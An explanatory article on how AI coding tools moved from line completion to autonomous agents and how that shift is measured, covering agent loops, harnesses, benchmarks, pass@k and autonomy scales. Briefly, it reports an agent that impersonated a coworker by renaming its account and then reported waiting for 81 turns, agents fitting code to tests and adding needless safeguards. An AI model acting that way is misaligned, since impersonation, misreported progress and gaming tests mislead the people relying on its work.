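# From coding assistance to autonomous completion of software tasks, and how such capability shifts are measured

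## Coding tools, coding agents and how they are tested

AI coding tools use a language model, software that generates text after training on very large amounts of it, to write or change computer code. Around 2021, these tools suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. By 2026, many of them take a description of a task, work through it and return a finished change that they have already tested. In the older use, called coding assistance, a person directs the work and accepts or rejects each piece of code. In the newer use, called end-to-end task completion, the model completes the described task without a person steering the steps in between.

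A move from assistance to completion is a capability shift because it changes which kinds of work people can hand to a model. A higher test score alone is not such a shift. Researchers want to know when these shifts happen and how far they go, both in programming and in cybersecurity, where a model might go from helping with single steps to carrying out a whole operation. Much of their evidence comes from standardised tests, and the programming tests use elements of ordinary software work.

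### A software task, from report to repair

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, which GitHub, the main website for hosting code, compares to a folder. Unlike an ordinary folder, a repository also keeps the earlier versions of each file.

Suppose a calendar program shows the wrong day to people in Auckland. One of them opens an issue, which is a written report attached to the repository with a discussion thread. A programmer reads it, searches for the code that converts times, and finds that the conversion ignores the time zone. Finding the right place in the code may take an afternoon, even if the repair is only three lines long.

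The next step is automated testing. An automated test is a small program that calls one part of the software with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a test might give the calendar a certain moment in Auckland and check that it returns Tuesday. A careful programmer adds a new test with the repair that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The older tests also matter because they catch a repair that fixes the calendar but breaks the reminders.

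The programmer then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the change into the main copy of the code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, collaborators can discuss the change line by line, and automated checks can run against it. A maintainer, someone who manages the repository, then accepts ("merges") the change or rejects it. A maintainer can reject a change that passes every test, for instance because it is clumsy or fixes the problem in the wrong place.

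### Completing a line, answering a question, acting as an agent

The simplest way to use a model on such a task is to let it complete a line. As the programmer types, the tool suggests a continuation, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* describes this as "predictive text for programmers". In a chat, the programmer describes a problem in plain words and gets back an explanation or some code to paste in, run and check. GitHub groups completion and chat as assistive features, meaning that people use them while working on the task themselves.

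A person using a coding agent describes the outcome they want. The agent then finds the relevant code, changes it and runs the tests "without you directing each search, edit, and test run", as Microsoft's *Build with AI in VS Code* puts it. On GitHub, a person can assign an issue to an agent, as they would to a colleague, and get a pull request back. The person still reviews the result and decides whether to keep it.

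The same model can be used for all of these. Running an agent is not necessarily end-to-end completion, because a person who interrupts, adds information or redirects the work every few minutes is still steering.

### The agent loop on one small bug

A language model on its own produces only text, so it cannot open a file or run a test. An agent overcomes this limit by running the model in a cycle, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A surrounding program sends the model the person's request and a list of available tools. If the model's reply includes a tool request, such as a command to run, the program runs it, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message for the user and no tool request.

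Anthropic's documentation for its agent Claude Code gives a worked example. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, without saying what is wrong with the file or in what order to proceed. The model first requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. With both in its input, it edits auth.ts and requests the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it writes a one-sentence report, and the loop ends because that reply contains no tool request.

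In that example the first repair works. When a repair fails, the new error message becomes part of the model's input and the next edit can respond to it. This is the main practical difference from a chat, where a mistake stays in the answer until the person runs the code and reports back. Some agents also catch mistakes before any test runs. SWE-agent, a research system built at Princeton (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, *SWE-agent*, 2024), checks every edit for syntax errors, which break the grammar of the programming language. It discards an invalid edit, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again.

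An agent's final report does not prove that it completed the task. In its guidance on testing agents, Anthropic gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may report a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For code, the outcome is the state of the files at the end of the run.

### The harness and the token budget

The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the program that supplies the tools, manages the model's memory and runs the loop. It determines how much of a file the model sees at once, what happens to old output and when a run must stop. Microsoft treats the choice of harness and model as separate settings.

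Yang and colleagues measured how much the harness matters by varying it while keeping the same model, GPT-4 Turbo. On 300 bug-fixing tasks, the model solved 11% with only a plain command line and 18% with tools designed for it, including a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time and an editor that checks syntax. But a search tool that showed matches one at a time lowered the rate to 12%, below the 15.7% the model reached with no special search tool. The model tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget or its memory before it had fixed anything.

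A score on a coding test therefore measures a model and its harness together. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives every model the same minimal harness, whose only tool is a command line. This makes the comparison fairer, but it may understate what a model can do in a harness that its developer has tuned for it.

A score also depends on the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt. Tokens are chunks of text about the size of a word or part of one. An agent uses many tokens because every file it opens and every page of test output is added to the text the model must process on the next pass.

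The budget differs from the context window, which is the most text a model can handle in a single call. Bolin points out that an agent might fill the window by making hundreds of tool calls on one request. Harnesses then replace the older part of the record with a summary and continue the run. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that this summary may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

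Testers and users often limit a run by money or by passes through the loop instead of by tokens. Yang and colleagues allowed four dollars per task and, when a run went over, submitted whatever edits it had made. A limit of two passes would have stopped the auth.ts run just before the edit. Someone who saw only the result would record a failure and could not tell whether the model was unable to make the repair or the run was too short.

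### Two designs for a coding test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Two benchmarks reflect quite different ideas of what a programming task is.

HumanEval, introduced by OpenAI researchers in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), is a set of 164 short problems in the programming language Python. In each problem, the model receives the opening line of a function (a small, named piece of a program that takes an input and returns a result) and a description of what the function should do. The model then writes the rest. One of the easier problems is to add one to every number in a list, and a harder one is to unscramble a text whose letters have been rotated in groups of three.

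Each answer is run against a set of tests, 7.7 per problem on average, and counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Chen and colleagues preferred this to comparing the answer with a reference solution, since many differently written programs do the same job. When they tried a standard measure of textual similarity, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. They wrote every problem by hand because their model had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to well-known puzzles are easy to find.

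A HumanEval prompt contains everything the model needs to solve the problem. The model doesn't have to search other files or avoid breaking an existing program.

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each repair and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

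For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair, and must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The issue averages 195 words, and the codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. The original programmer's repair changed about 33 lines, usually in one or two files, so much of the difficulty is finding the code to change.

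A patch must pass two groups of tests, but it need not resemble the original repair. The first group contains at least one test that fails on the old code and should pass after the repair. The second, with a median of 51 tests, checks that features that worked before still work. The agent does not see the tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, which announced a human-checked selection of these tasks. If it did, it could write code that passes them without fixing the fault.

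This design does not require an agent. In the first experiments by Jimenez and colleagues, a search program picked out files that seemed relevant and the model wrote its patch in one go. In almost half of the tasks, the search program missed every file that the real repair had changed, at one of the size limits they tried. The model then had no way to keep searching for the right files, as an agent can.

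### One attempt or several

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. Benchmarks therefore use pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts.

To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues generated 200 answers to each problem. For a problem with n answers, of which c are correct, they used the formula

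pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and averaged the result over all problems. C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to pick k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of possible picks that contain only wrong answers. Take ten answers of which two are correct. Pass@1 is 20%. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 56 of those picks contain no correct answer, which puts pass@5 at 78%.

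The two measures can differ widely. Codex, the model in that 2021 paper (OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent), had a 0.5% chance of solving the unscrambling problem on any one try. Its chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent tries, which is what pass@100 measures, was about 39%.

Pass@k also assumes that tests are available to pick out the correct answer, but a person who wants code written usually doesn't have them. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one answer each, and 77.5% with a hundred answers each and the tests to choose among them. When the researchers instead chose the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Pass@1 is therefore the closer guide for a person who hands over a task and gets one result back, while pass@k is more informative when checking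 is easy and reliable, so that wrong answers can be discarded with little effort.

One attempt involves much more work on SWE-bench than on HumanEval. On HumanEval the model writes its code once, while an agent's attempt on SWE-bench is a complete run that includes all its searches, edits, failed tests and corrections. Only the final state of the code counts. Chance still affects the results. When Yang and colleagues ran their agent six times on the same 300 tasks, the overall success rate changed little between runs, but which tasks it solved changed considerably.

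## What counts as completing a whole software task

A software task involves seven kinds of work: choosing the task, specifying what the result should do, planning the change, writing it, checking it, deciding whether to accept it into the product, and taking responsibility for any faults that appear later. In end-to-end task completion, the model plans, writes and checks the change, then returns a finished result. A person does the other four kinds of work.

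| Part of the work | Coding assistance | Agent steered by a person | End-to-end completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Person | Person | Person |
| Specifying it | Person | Person, often with changes during the run | Person, before the run |
| Planning | Person | Both | Model |
| Writing | Model suggests; person accepts or rejects each piece | Mostly the model | Model |
| Checking | Person | Both | Model |
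| Accepting | Person | Person | Person |
| Answering for later faults | Person | Person | Person |

Even full delegation in this sense leaves the person with much to do. Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Software Engineering*, expect this to continue as agents improve, because software goals involve values, priorities and trade-offs that need an accountable human owner.

### Between assistance and full delegation

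Much of the recorded use of coding agents belongs in the table's middle column. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. However, Anthropic counts "what to do" and "what counts as done" as planning, while the table puts these under choosing and specifying, so the 70% doesn't necessarily mean that people designed most of the changes. The study also leaves out runs with no person present, where delegation is probably most complete.

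Some developers approve a plan and then let the agent carry it out. *Waypoint* (2026) tests a tool for this, and 14 of its 16 participants preferred the tool for large or risky changes. Approving a plan only permits the agent to try it, so someone still has to check the resulting code. The developer's work can also be hard to separate from the agent's, even before the run starts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers often wrote part of the code themselves during planning to show the agent what they wanted.

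Supervising an agent takes work. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use their usual agents and found seven stages of supervision: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing code by hand and updating reusable instructions. A developer who writes a good instruction file may hardly need to steer the next run.

### Four measures of something else

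A model can be good at single steps and still fail to finish the task. If a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and no mistake can be undone, it would finish about 36% of such tasks (0.95²⁰). *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses its title phrase for this difference between skill at one step and reliable completion of many.

Agents can correct their mistakes but often don't. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and most of them involved answering questions, so the percentages may not apply to programming.

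How long an agent runs unattended is also a poor guide to whether it has completed a task. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find a repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed the chat account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, and the agent had not copied the repository.

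Agent hours are harder to interpret when they are added up across many agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this equals 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, summed over agents that may work simultaneously. The figure doesn't measure how much of the work was good.

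The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of delegation. A programmer who approves AI suggestions one at a time can end up with a file that is 90% machine-written, while an agent that finds and repairs the calendar fault on its own contributes only three lines. The share of work that involves AI can be much larger than the share that people hand over. *Anthropic Study* (2025), a news summary of research on Anthropic's own engineers, reports that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work but could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work.

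Use of agents can grow even if their capabilities stay the same. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the share of active ChatGPT and Codex users at outside organisations who used Codex rose from just above 0% in August 2025 to around 17%. Cheaper access or better training for users could produce such a rise with the same model. Axios also reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users had handed over work that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. That figure counts requests, and the agents may not have completed all of the work.

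Adoption and running time can move in opposite directions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, while the longest stretches of uninterrupted work became somewhat shorter. A developer's decision to do a task without an agent also doesn't show that an agent would fail at it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

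### The horizon a task requires and the horizon a run uses

Chen, Wang and Qu define a task's horizon as the number of decisions, actions or interactions needed to complete it from its starting state. This required horizon depends on the task and its environment, not on the agent attempting it. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from the realised horizon, which is the length of an actual run. For example, an agent that fails repeatedly can use eighty operations on a task that requires twenty.

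The auth.ts repair took five operations. If the agent's first three edits had failed, each failure would have added another edit and another test run, for a total of eleven operations. That longer run would look like a longer piece of autonomous work, but the agent would have completed the same task less efficiently, so a better agent may produce shorter runs.

The realised horizon can also be measured in several units, including passes through the loop, tokens, elapsed time and changes to outside systems. The agent that waited for Alex Turner took 98 actions but changed outside systems only twice, when it renamed the account and sent the misdirected message. Wang and colleagues cite a simulated vending business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple.

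Time-horizon measurements describe a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, not by how long the model runs. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. The two figures are compatible because a model may work faster than a person, and people interrupt it in ordinary use.

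### Four hard cases

If an agent asks one question and then finishes the task, whether it completed the task end to end depends on what it asked. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, give the example of an academic's website, where a list of publications is an obvious inclusion but only the academic can decide whether to show their grade average. Answering that question completes the specification, which was the person's job anyway, so the run still counts. If the agent asks which of two designs to use, the person is doing some of the planning and the case is mixed.

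In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Anthropic found that Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. A model that doesn't ask can leave a task incomplete. One SWE-bench task requests support for a new file format in an astronomy library. Programmers on such a project would normally add both reading and writing, but the models that Gu and colleagues discuss added only reading. They might have avoided this by asking whether the request included writing.

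An agent whose code passes every test but needs an hour of human repair has not completed the task, because a person did part of the writing and checking. It may still have saved that person most of a working day. Records of successful runs can easily omit the repair. Anthropic counts a session as a "verified success" if a model judges that the person achieved their aim and the transcript contains at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests or saved changes that match the work. This measure cannot show whether anyone later rewrote or discarded the code, or whether a project's maintainers would accept it.

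An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten is harder to classify. If an automatic checker reliably picks out the good result, the agent and checker together can complete the task without a person, though not every time. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts produce at least one success about 65% of the time. If a person reads all ten results, that person has done the checking. Gu and colleagues describe programmers who work in much this way, regenerating code until they get something acceptable. Repeated attempts also require that failures be harmless, which is true of a bad patch that can be discarded but not of a message already sent to a customer.

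An agent that finishes a thousand short tasks in a row has completed a thousand tasks, not one long one. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish an episode, which is one attempt at a task, from a session, which may contain many episodes. If an agent adds the same licence notice to a thousand files, a mistake in file 400 has no effect on file 401. Wang and colleagues reserve "long-horizon" for tasks whose outcome depends materially on keeping track of earlier work, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems across many interactions. Moving a thousand connected files to a new programming language could meet this definition, because an early choice about how to represent dates would constrain later choices.

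### Published levels of autonomy

Scales of automation predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known descendant is the car industry's levels of automated driving. Recent schemes for AI agents set the boundaries between levels in quite different places.

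*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work, and at level 2 a collaborator who shares it. At level 3 the user is a consultant who gives advice and preferences, and at level 4 an approver who steps in only when the agent is blocked or needs a signature. At level 5 the user can only watch or switch the agent off. End-to-end completion corresponds roughly to levels 4 and 5. An agent that asks for a missing password still fits level 4, but asking for the user's preferences suggests level 3.

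Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent can run alone on an easy job. A product's autonomy level therefore depends on how its developer set it up, and may be well below what the model could manage.

Feng and colleagues proposed, but did not test, an "assisted evaluation" to measure how much human help an agent needs. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen target, a person gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. The least help it needs to do so determines its level of autonomy. This would distinguish an agent that needs one approval from an agent that needs constant direction, whereas both would fail an ordinary benchmark.

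Hassan and colleagues rate systems from 0 to 5 by how abstract an assignment they can accept. A level 2 system turns the description of a function into code. A level 3 system can take a technical goal, such as "add a caching layer", and plan and carry out the changes. This level is the closest match to end-to-end completion, and they wrote in 2025 that Claude Code and Codex were aimed at it. A level 4 system would take a standing mandate, such as keeping a payment service reliable, and work out the goals itself, so it would do part of the work of choosing tasks.

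Several simpler schemes exist:

- *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) divides by the unit of work: lines, then functions and files, then whole features and tickets.
- *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) uses the degree of control that developers delegate, and applies it to activities such as planning, code generation and integration.
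- BLOG@CACM's *Claude 4’s Agency in Practice* divides by how much guidance a model needs. Its author, a software engineering manager, asked three models for the same plugin. Claude Opus 4 needed two follow-up prompts, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had no fully working plugin after more than ten exchanges. This was a single task with a single user.
- Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, includes a scale for how many agents a person coordinates. At the top, software takes jobs from a queue and the person steps in only when something fails.

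A system can rank high on one scale and low on another. An agent that writes one small function without help is highly autonomous on Feng and colleagues' scale, but Hassan and colleagues would put it at level 2. A claim that agents have "moved up a level" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the scale.

### The MIT-led study and what has changed since

An MIT-led study by Gu and colleagues, published in March 2025 with researchers from Berkeley, Cornell and Stanford, identifies nine obstacles to automated software engineering. In MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), Gu said that "code completion is the easy part; the hard part is everything else." Some of the obstacles concern the models' knowledge of rare programming languages, changing versions of software libraries and code whose logic is hard even for experts. Others arise from the size of real projects, where models must find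 the relevant code, understand how its parts fit together and design a structure that will last. The rest are weak benchmarks, poor use of tools and difficult collaboration with people.

Gu and colleagues' description of tools is the most outdated part of their account. They wrote that most AI coding systems did not invoke programming tools, but today's coding agents routinely search files, edit them and run tests. They also wrote that models rarely asked for clarification. By early 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that it may still ask at the wrong moments.

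The study placed most systems at low or medium autonomy, and this too has changed greatly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human intervention. The rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are a company's estimates for its own agents on its own work, so other organisations may see different rates.

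Agents still struggle more with some tasks than others. EconoTimes reports an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the text the agents produced, which may reflect researchers' choice to do the planning themselves as much as the agents' limits.

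## How coding models came to complete whole tasks

The first coding models in wide use could only continue text. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025), the original GitHub Copilot ran on Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested on HumanEval in 2021. Copilot suggested code at the cursor, and the programmer did the rest of the work.

Chat tools spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Programmers could ask for a correction when an answer failed, but they still had to run the code and paste the error messages into the chat. The agent loop later automated these steps.

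### The first agents

By 2023, programmers were using AutoGPT, an open-source agent that ran on GPT-4, to write and debug code, according to *Coding Agents Proliferate*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Devin, a commercial agent from the company Cognition, and SWE-agent, the Princeton system, followed in 2024. Both turned a request into a plan and carried it out with a command line and a code editor. On SWE-bench, Devin resolved 13.9% of the tasks it attempted and SWE-agent with GPT-4 resolved 12.3%, while Claude 3, the best general-purpose model, resolved 4.8%. SWE-agent works with any language model, so its gain came largely from the harness.

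Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, thinks capable language models had to come before tool use. In an October 2025 interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described working at OpenAI on an earlier agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse and learned by trial and error. The agent typed and clicked at random and almost never succeeded, so it had little to learn from. A language model starts with enough knowledge of text and code to make sensible attempts.

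### Reasoning, and practice on work with an answer key

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, arrived in late 2024. They let an agent plan a task and leave the simpler steps to cheaper models, according to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, DeepLearning.AI's review of 2025. Developers later made the amount of reasoning adjustable, so one model could use many tokens on a plan and few on a small edit. The benefit of more reasoning varies. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76.5% at the "high" setting and 77.9% at "extra high".

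Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. Karpathy explained it to Patel with a maths problem. The model might make a hundred attempts, and a checker compares each final answer with the correct one. If three are right, training makes every token in those three attempts more likely. The method is crude, because a successful attempt may include several wrong steps, and training reinforces those too. Karpathy called it "sucking supervision through a straw" because a long piece of work yields a single number.

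Reinforcement learning suits software because automated tests can check a model's answers. OpenAI used it to train codex-1, the model behind the coding agent it launched in May 2025. *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes codex-1 as a version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model trained on real coding tasks in many environments. The training aimed to make the model write code in a style human reviewers would accept and run tests repeatedly until they passed. OpenAI did not give the number of tasks or say exactly how it scored the model's work.

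The evidence for Anthropic's models is less direct. Simon Willison, an independent programmer with a widely read blog on language models, writes in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) that both companies spent most of 2025 on reinforcement learning with automatically checkable results, especially for use with their own harnesses. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5, its main coding model at the end of that year, does not describe the training. The company also kept the training details of the next version private, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*.

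The products changed alongside the models. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as an agent for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. OpenAI followed in April with Codex CLI, an open-source terminal agent. In May, OpenAI added the cloud version of Codex, which gives each task its own isolated copy of the repository, and GitHub introduced its Copilot coding agent. At the time, Codex tasks typically took one to 30 minutes, and users could not redirect the agent during a run. OpenAI's engineers mostly gave it repetitive, well-defined jobs such as renaming things and writing tests.

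Models that test their own work can complete larger jobs when good tests already exist. In December 2025, Willison asked Codex CLI, running GPT-5.2, to translate a program that reads web pages from Python into JavaScript. Another programmer had built the Python version with agents that checked their work against a large public collection of tests for such programs. Few software tasks have such complete tests. The translation took four and a half hours, and Willison aimed to put in as little effort as possible.

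### Keeping a long run on course

When a long run outgrows the context window, the harness summarises the older part of the record, a step known as compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows in this way. OpenAI had observed it working on single tasks for more than 24 hours. Claude Code already used compaction, as Willison pointed out on the day of release. The advance was probably in training the model to continue from such summaries, though OpenAI's announcement includes no comparison that isolates the effect of that training.

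Agents can also divide the record of their work among several context windows. By the end of 2025, some used one subagent (a separate run of the model with its own context window) to set up the work and track progress, and others to write the code. A subagent can read forty files to find one function and return only the answer, which adds very little to the main agent's window. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that context management, memory and subagents together raised the model's score on a research test by almost 15 percentage points, but it does not separate their contributions.

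Recovery from errors has the least public documentation. OpenAI writes that Codex-Max keeps revising its work and fixing test failures until it succeeds, but gives no recovery rate. One of Anthropic's customers reported 50–75% fewer tool-request and build errors with Opus 4.5, which shows fewer mistakes rather than better recovery. Fewer mistakes still make a large difference on long tasks. In the earlier example of 20 steps with no recovery, cutting the error rate per step from 5% to 2.5% raises the completion rate from 36% to 60%.

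Karpathy's description of reinforcement learning suggests how a model might learn to recover from mistakes. If a model makes a mistake during an attempt, then corrects it and passes the tests, training reinforces the correction along with everything else in the attempt. This is an inference about current agents, and their makers have not documented it.

### The turning point of late 2025

Many programmers say their work changed in the last weeks of 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was widely regarded as the best model at the start of November. According to Willison, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 then each took the lead in turn, with Opus 4.5 doing so on 24 November.

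On 4 January 2026, Willison (2026) called GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 "an inflection point", where models get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line" and many harder coding problems become solvable. In May he wrote that coding agents had gone "from often-work to mostly-work", so a programmer could use them daily without spending most of the time fixing their mistakes. He dated both models to November, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December (*Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025).

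Karpathy's reversal was sharper. In October he told Patel that agents "just don't work" if one expects them to do the job of an employee or intern. Willison (2025) noted at the time that this was a stricter definition of "agent" than his own. But the definition doesn't explain the whole reversal, because Karpathy had also found ordinary coding agents "not net useful" for nanochat, the roughly 8,000 lines of code he had just written to cover every step in building a small version of ChatGPT. He had written his own routine for synchronizing eight processors, for example, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added needless safeguards and used outdated functions.

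Karpathy preferred autocomplete for such code, because pointing to a place in a file and typing a few letters conveys what he wants faster than a paragraph of English. He did find agents helpful for translating one component into Rust, a programming language he knew less well. For that task, he had tests to check the result and a Python version he fully understood.

Three months later Karpathy described a different routine, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In November he had written about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and in December the proportions were reversed. He called this the biggest change to how he coded in roughly two decades. On 26 February 2026, in a post that Willison reproduced, he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though he allowed for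 "a number of asterisks". The statement is stronger than his earlier practice supports, since in October he was already using Claude and Codex daily and calling them "extremely impressive".

In *November Inflection* (1 May 2026), Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, wrote that Opus 4.5, "coupled with the Claude Code harness, represented a key moment for using AI". He quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades and only later recognised the day he stopped as a transition.

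Others reported much the same. The writer Paul Ford, who once ran a software firm, had found the tools "halting and clumsy", but wrote that after November an agent could run for an hour and produce whole websites and apps that were "flawed, but credible". Max Woolf, who was sceptical of coding agents, tried to make the new models fail by giving them tasks that would have taken him months, but reported that they kept completing them correctly. LeadDev reported that Gergely Orosz, whose newsletter covers the software industry, called the November and December releases "the tipping point".

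### Better models, better harnesses, lower prices or a free fortnight

Willison attributes the models' improvement to a year of reinforcement learning. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025), written on the day of the model's release, describes a small, accidental test of this explanation. Willison had early access for a weekend and used Opus 4.5 in Claude Code for most of the work on a new version of his database tool, a change that touched 39 files. When his access expired on Sunday evening, he went back to Sonnet 4.5 for the remaining problems and "kept on working at the same pace".

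This is the closest these accounts come to changing the model while keeping the harness fixed, and it showed no difference. It is weak evidence that the models were equal, because only a few problems remained and both models may have been able to solve them. Still, Willison, the best-known witness to the turning point, did not notice it during his first two days with the model. He concluded that ordinary work was a poorer test of a new model than he had expected.

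The harness explanation is harder to separate from the first. Claude Code was nine months old by then, so the existence of a terminal agent cannot explain the date. But Anthropic updated it with the release of Opus 4.5. Its planning mode now asked questions before writing a plan that the user could edit, and the desktop app could run several sessions at once. OpenAI trained Codex-Max on tasks meant to make it a better collaborator in Codex CLI. When a developer trains a model for a particular harness, it may not be possible to separate their contributions cleanly. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, Osmani also credits users' better written specifications and working methods, as well as better models.

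Opus 4.5 was also cheaper than earlier Opus models, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of the earlier price. At a medium setting, it matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. Sonnet cost $15 per million output tokens, so work that took $15 of Sonnet's output would take about $6 of Opus's. Anthropic also raised usage limits, giving subscribers on its higher plans roughly as many Opus tokens as they had previously had Sonnet tokens. Some of these subscribers may have been using Opus for everyday work for the first time, and would then have noticed a larger improvement than the one between successive Opus versions.

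But Anthropic's price cut cannot explain the improvements people saw in Codex. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on John D. Cook's blog, a researcher who uses Codex and not Claude Code reports that agents improved greatly in December and January. Karpathy named both Claude and Codex when he described the change.

Fowler and Willison both mention the Christmas break, which gave busy programmers time to try the new models. In a diary from those weeks on the blog Thought Eddies (2025), a programmer describes building an app and a game with Opus 4.5, which "hardly ever got stuck", and starting extra agents on small fixes while the main one worked. Holiday projects are a favourable test because they are usually new and small, and nobody depends on them. Osmani suspects that the change in Karpathy's habits may apply less to older software. Willison later retired many of his own holiday projects, and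 admits that nobody needed his slow, buggy version of JavaScript written in Python.

A holiday can explain when people noticed an improvement, but it doesn't easily explain why they kept using the tools. Willison describes the public coding record of Tobias Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify. It shows light activity from June to November 2025 and much more in December, January and February. The increase lasted well beyond the break, but this is one person's record, and it counts contributions without measuring their quality.

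The accounts fit best with a real improvement in models and harnesses together, which more people then noticed because prices were lower and they had free time. The accounts don't show how much each factor contributed.

### Dissent, and the limits of testimony

Some experienced users describe a more gradual change. The researcher on Cook's blog saw two improvements, one in the summer of 2025 and the other around the new year, and estimates that agents' share of his coding effort rose from 20% in August to about 60%. He once finished in four days work that he would have expected to take two months. But he remains "deeply involved in discussion" with the agent, so he still steers much of that 60%. His agents sometimes miss the larger problem, write far more code than necessary, or fit their code too closely to the tests, which is a risk when models are trained on test results.

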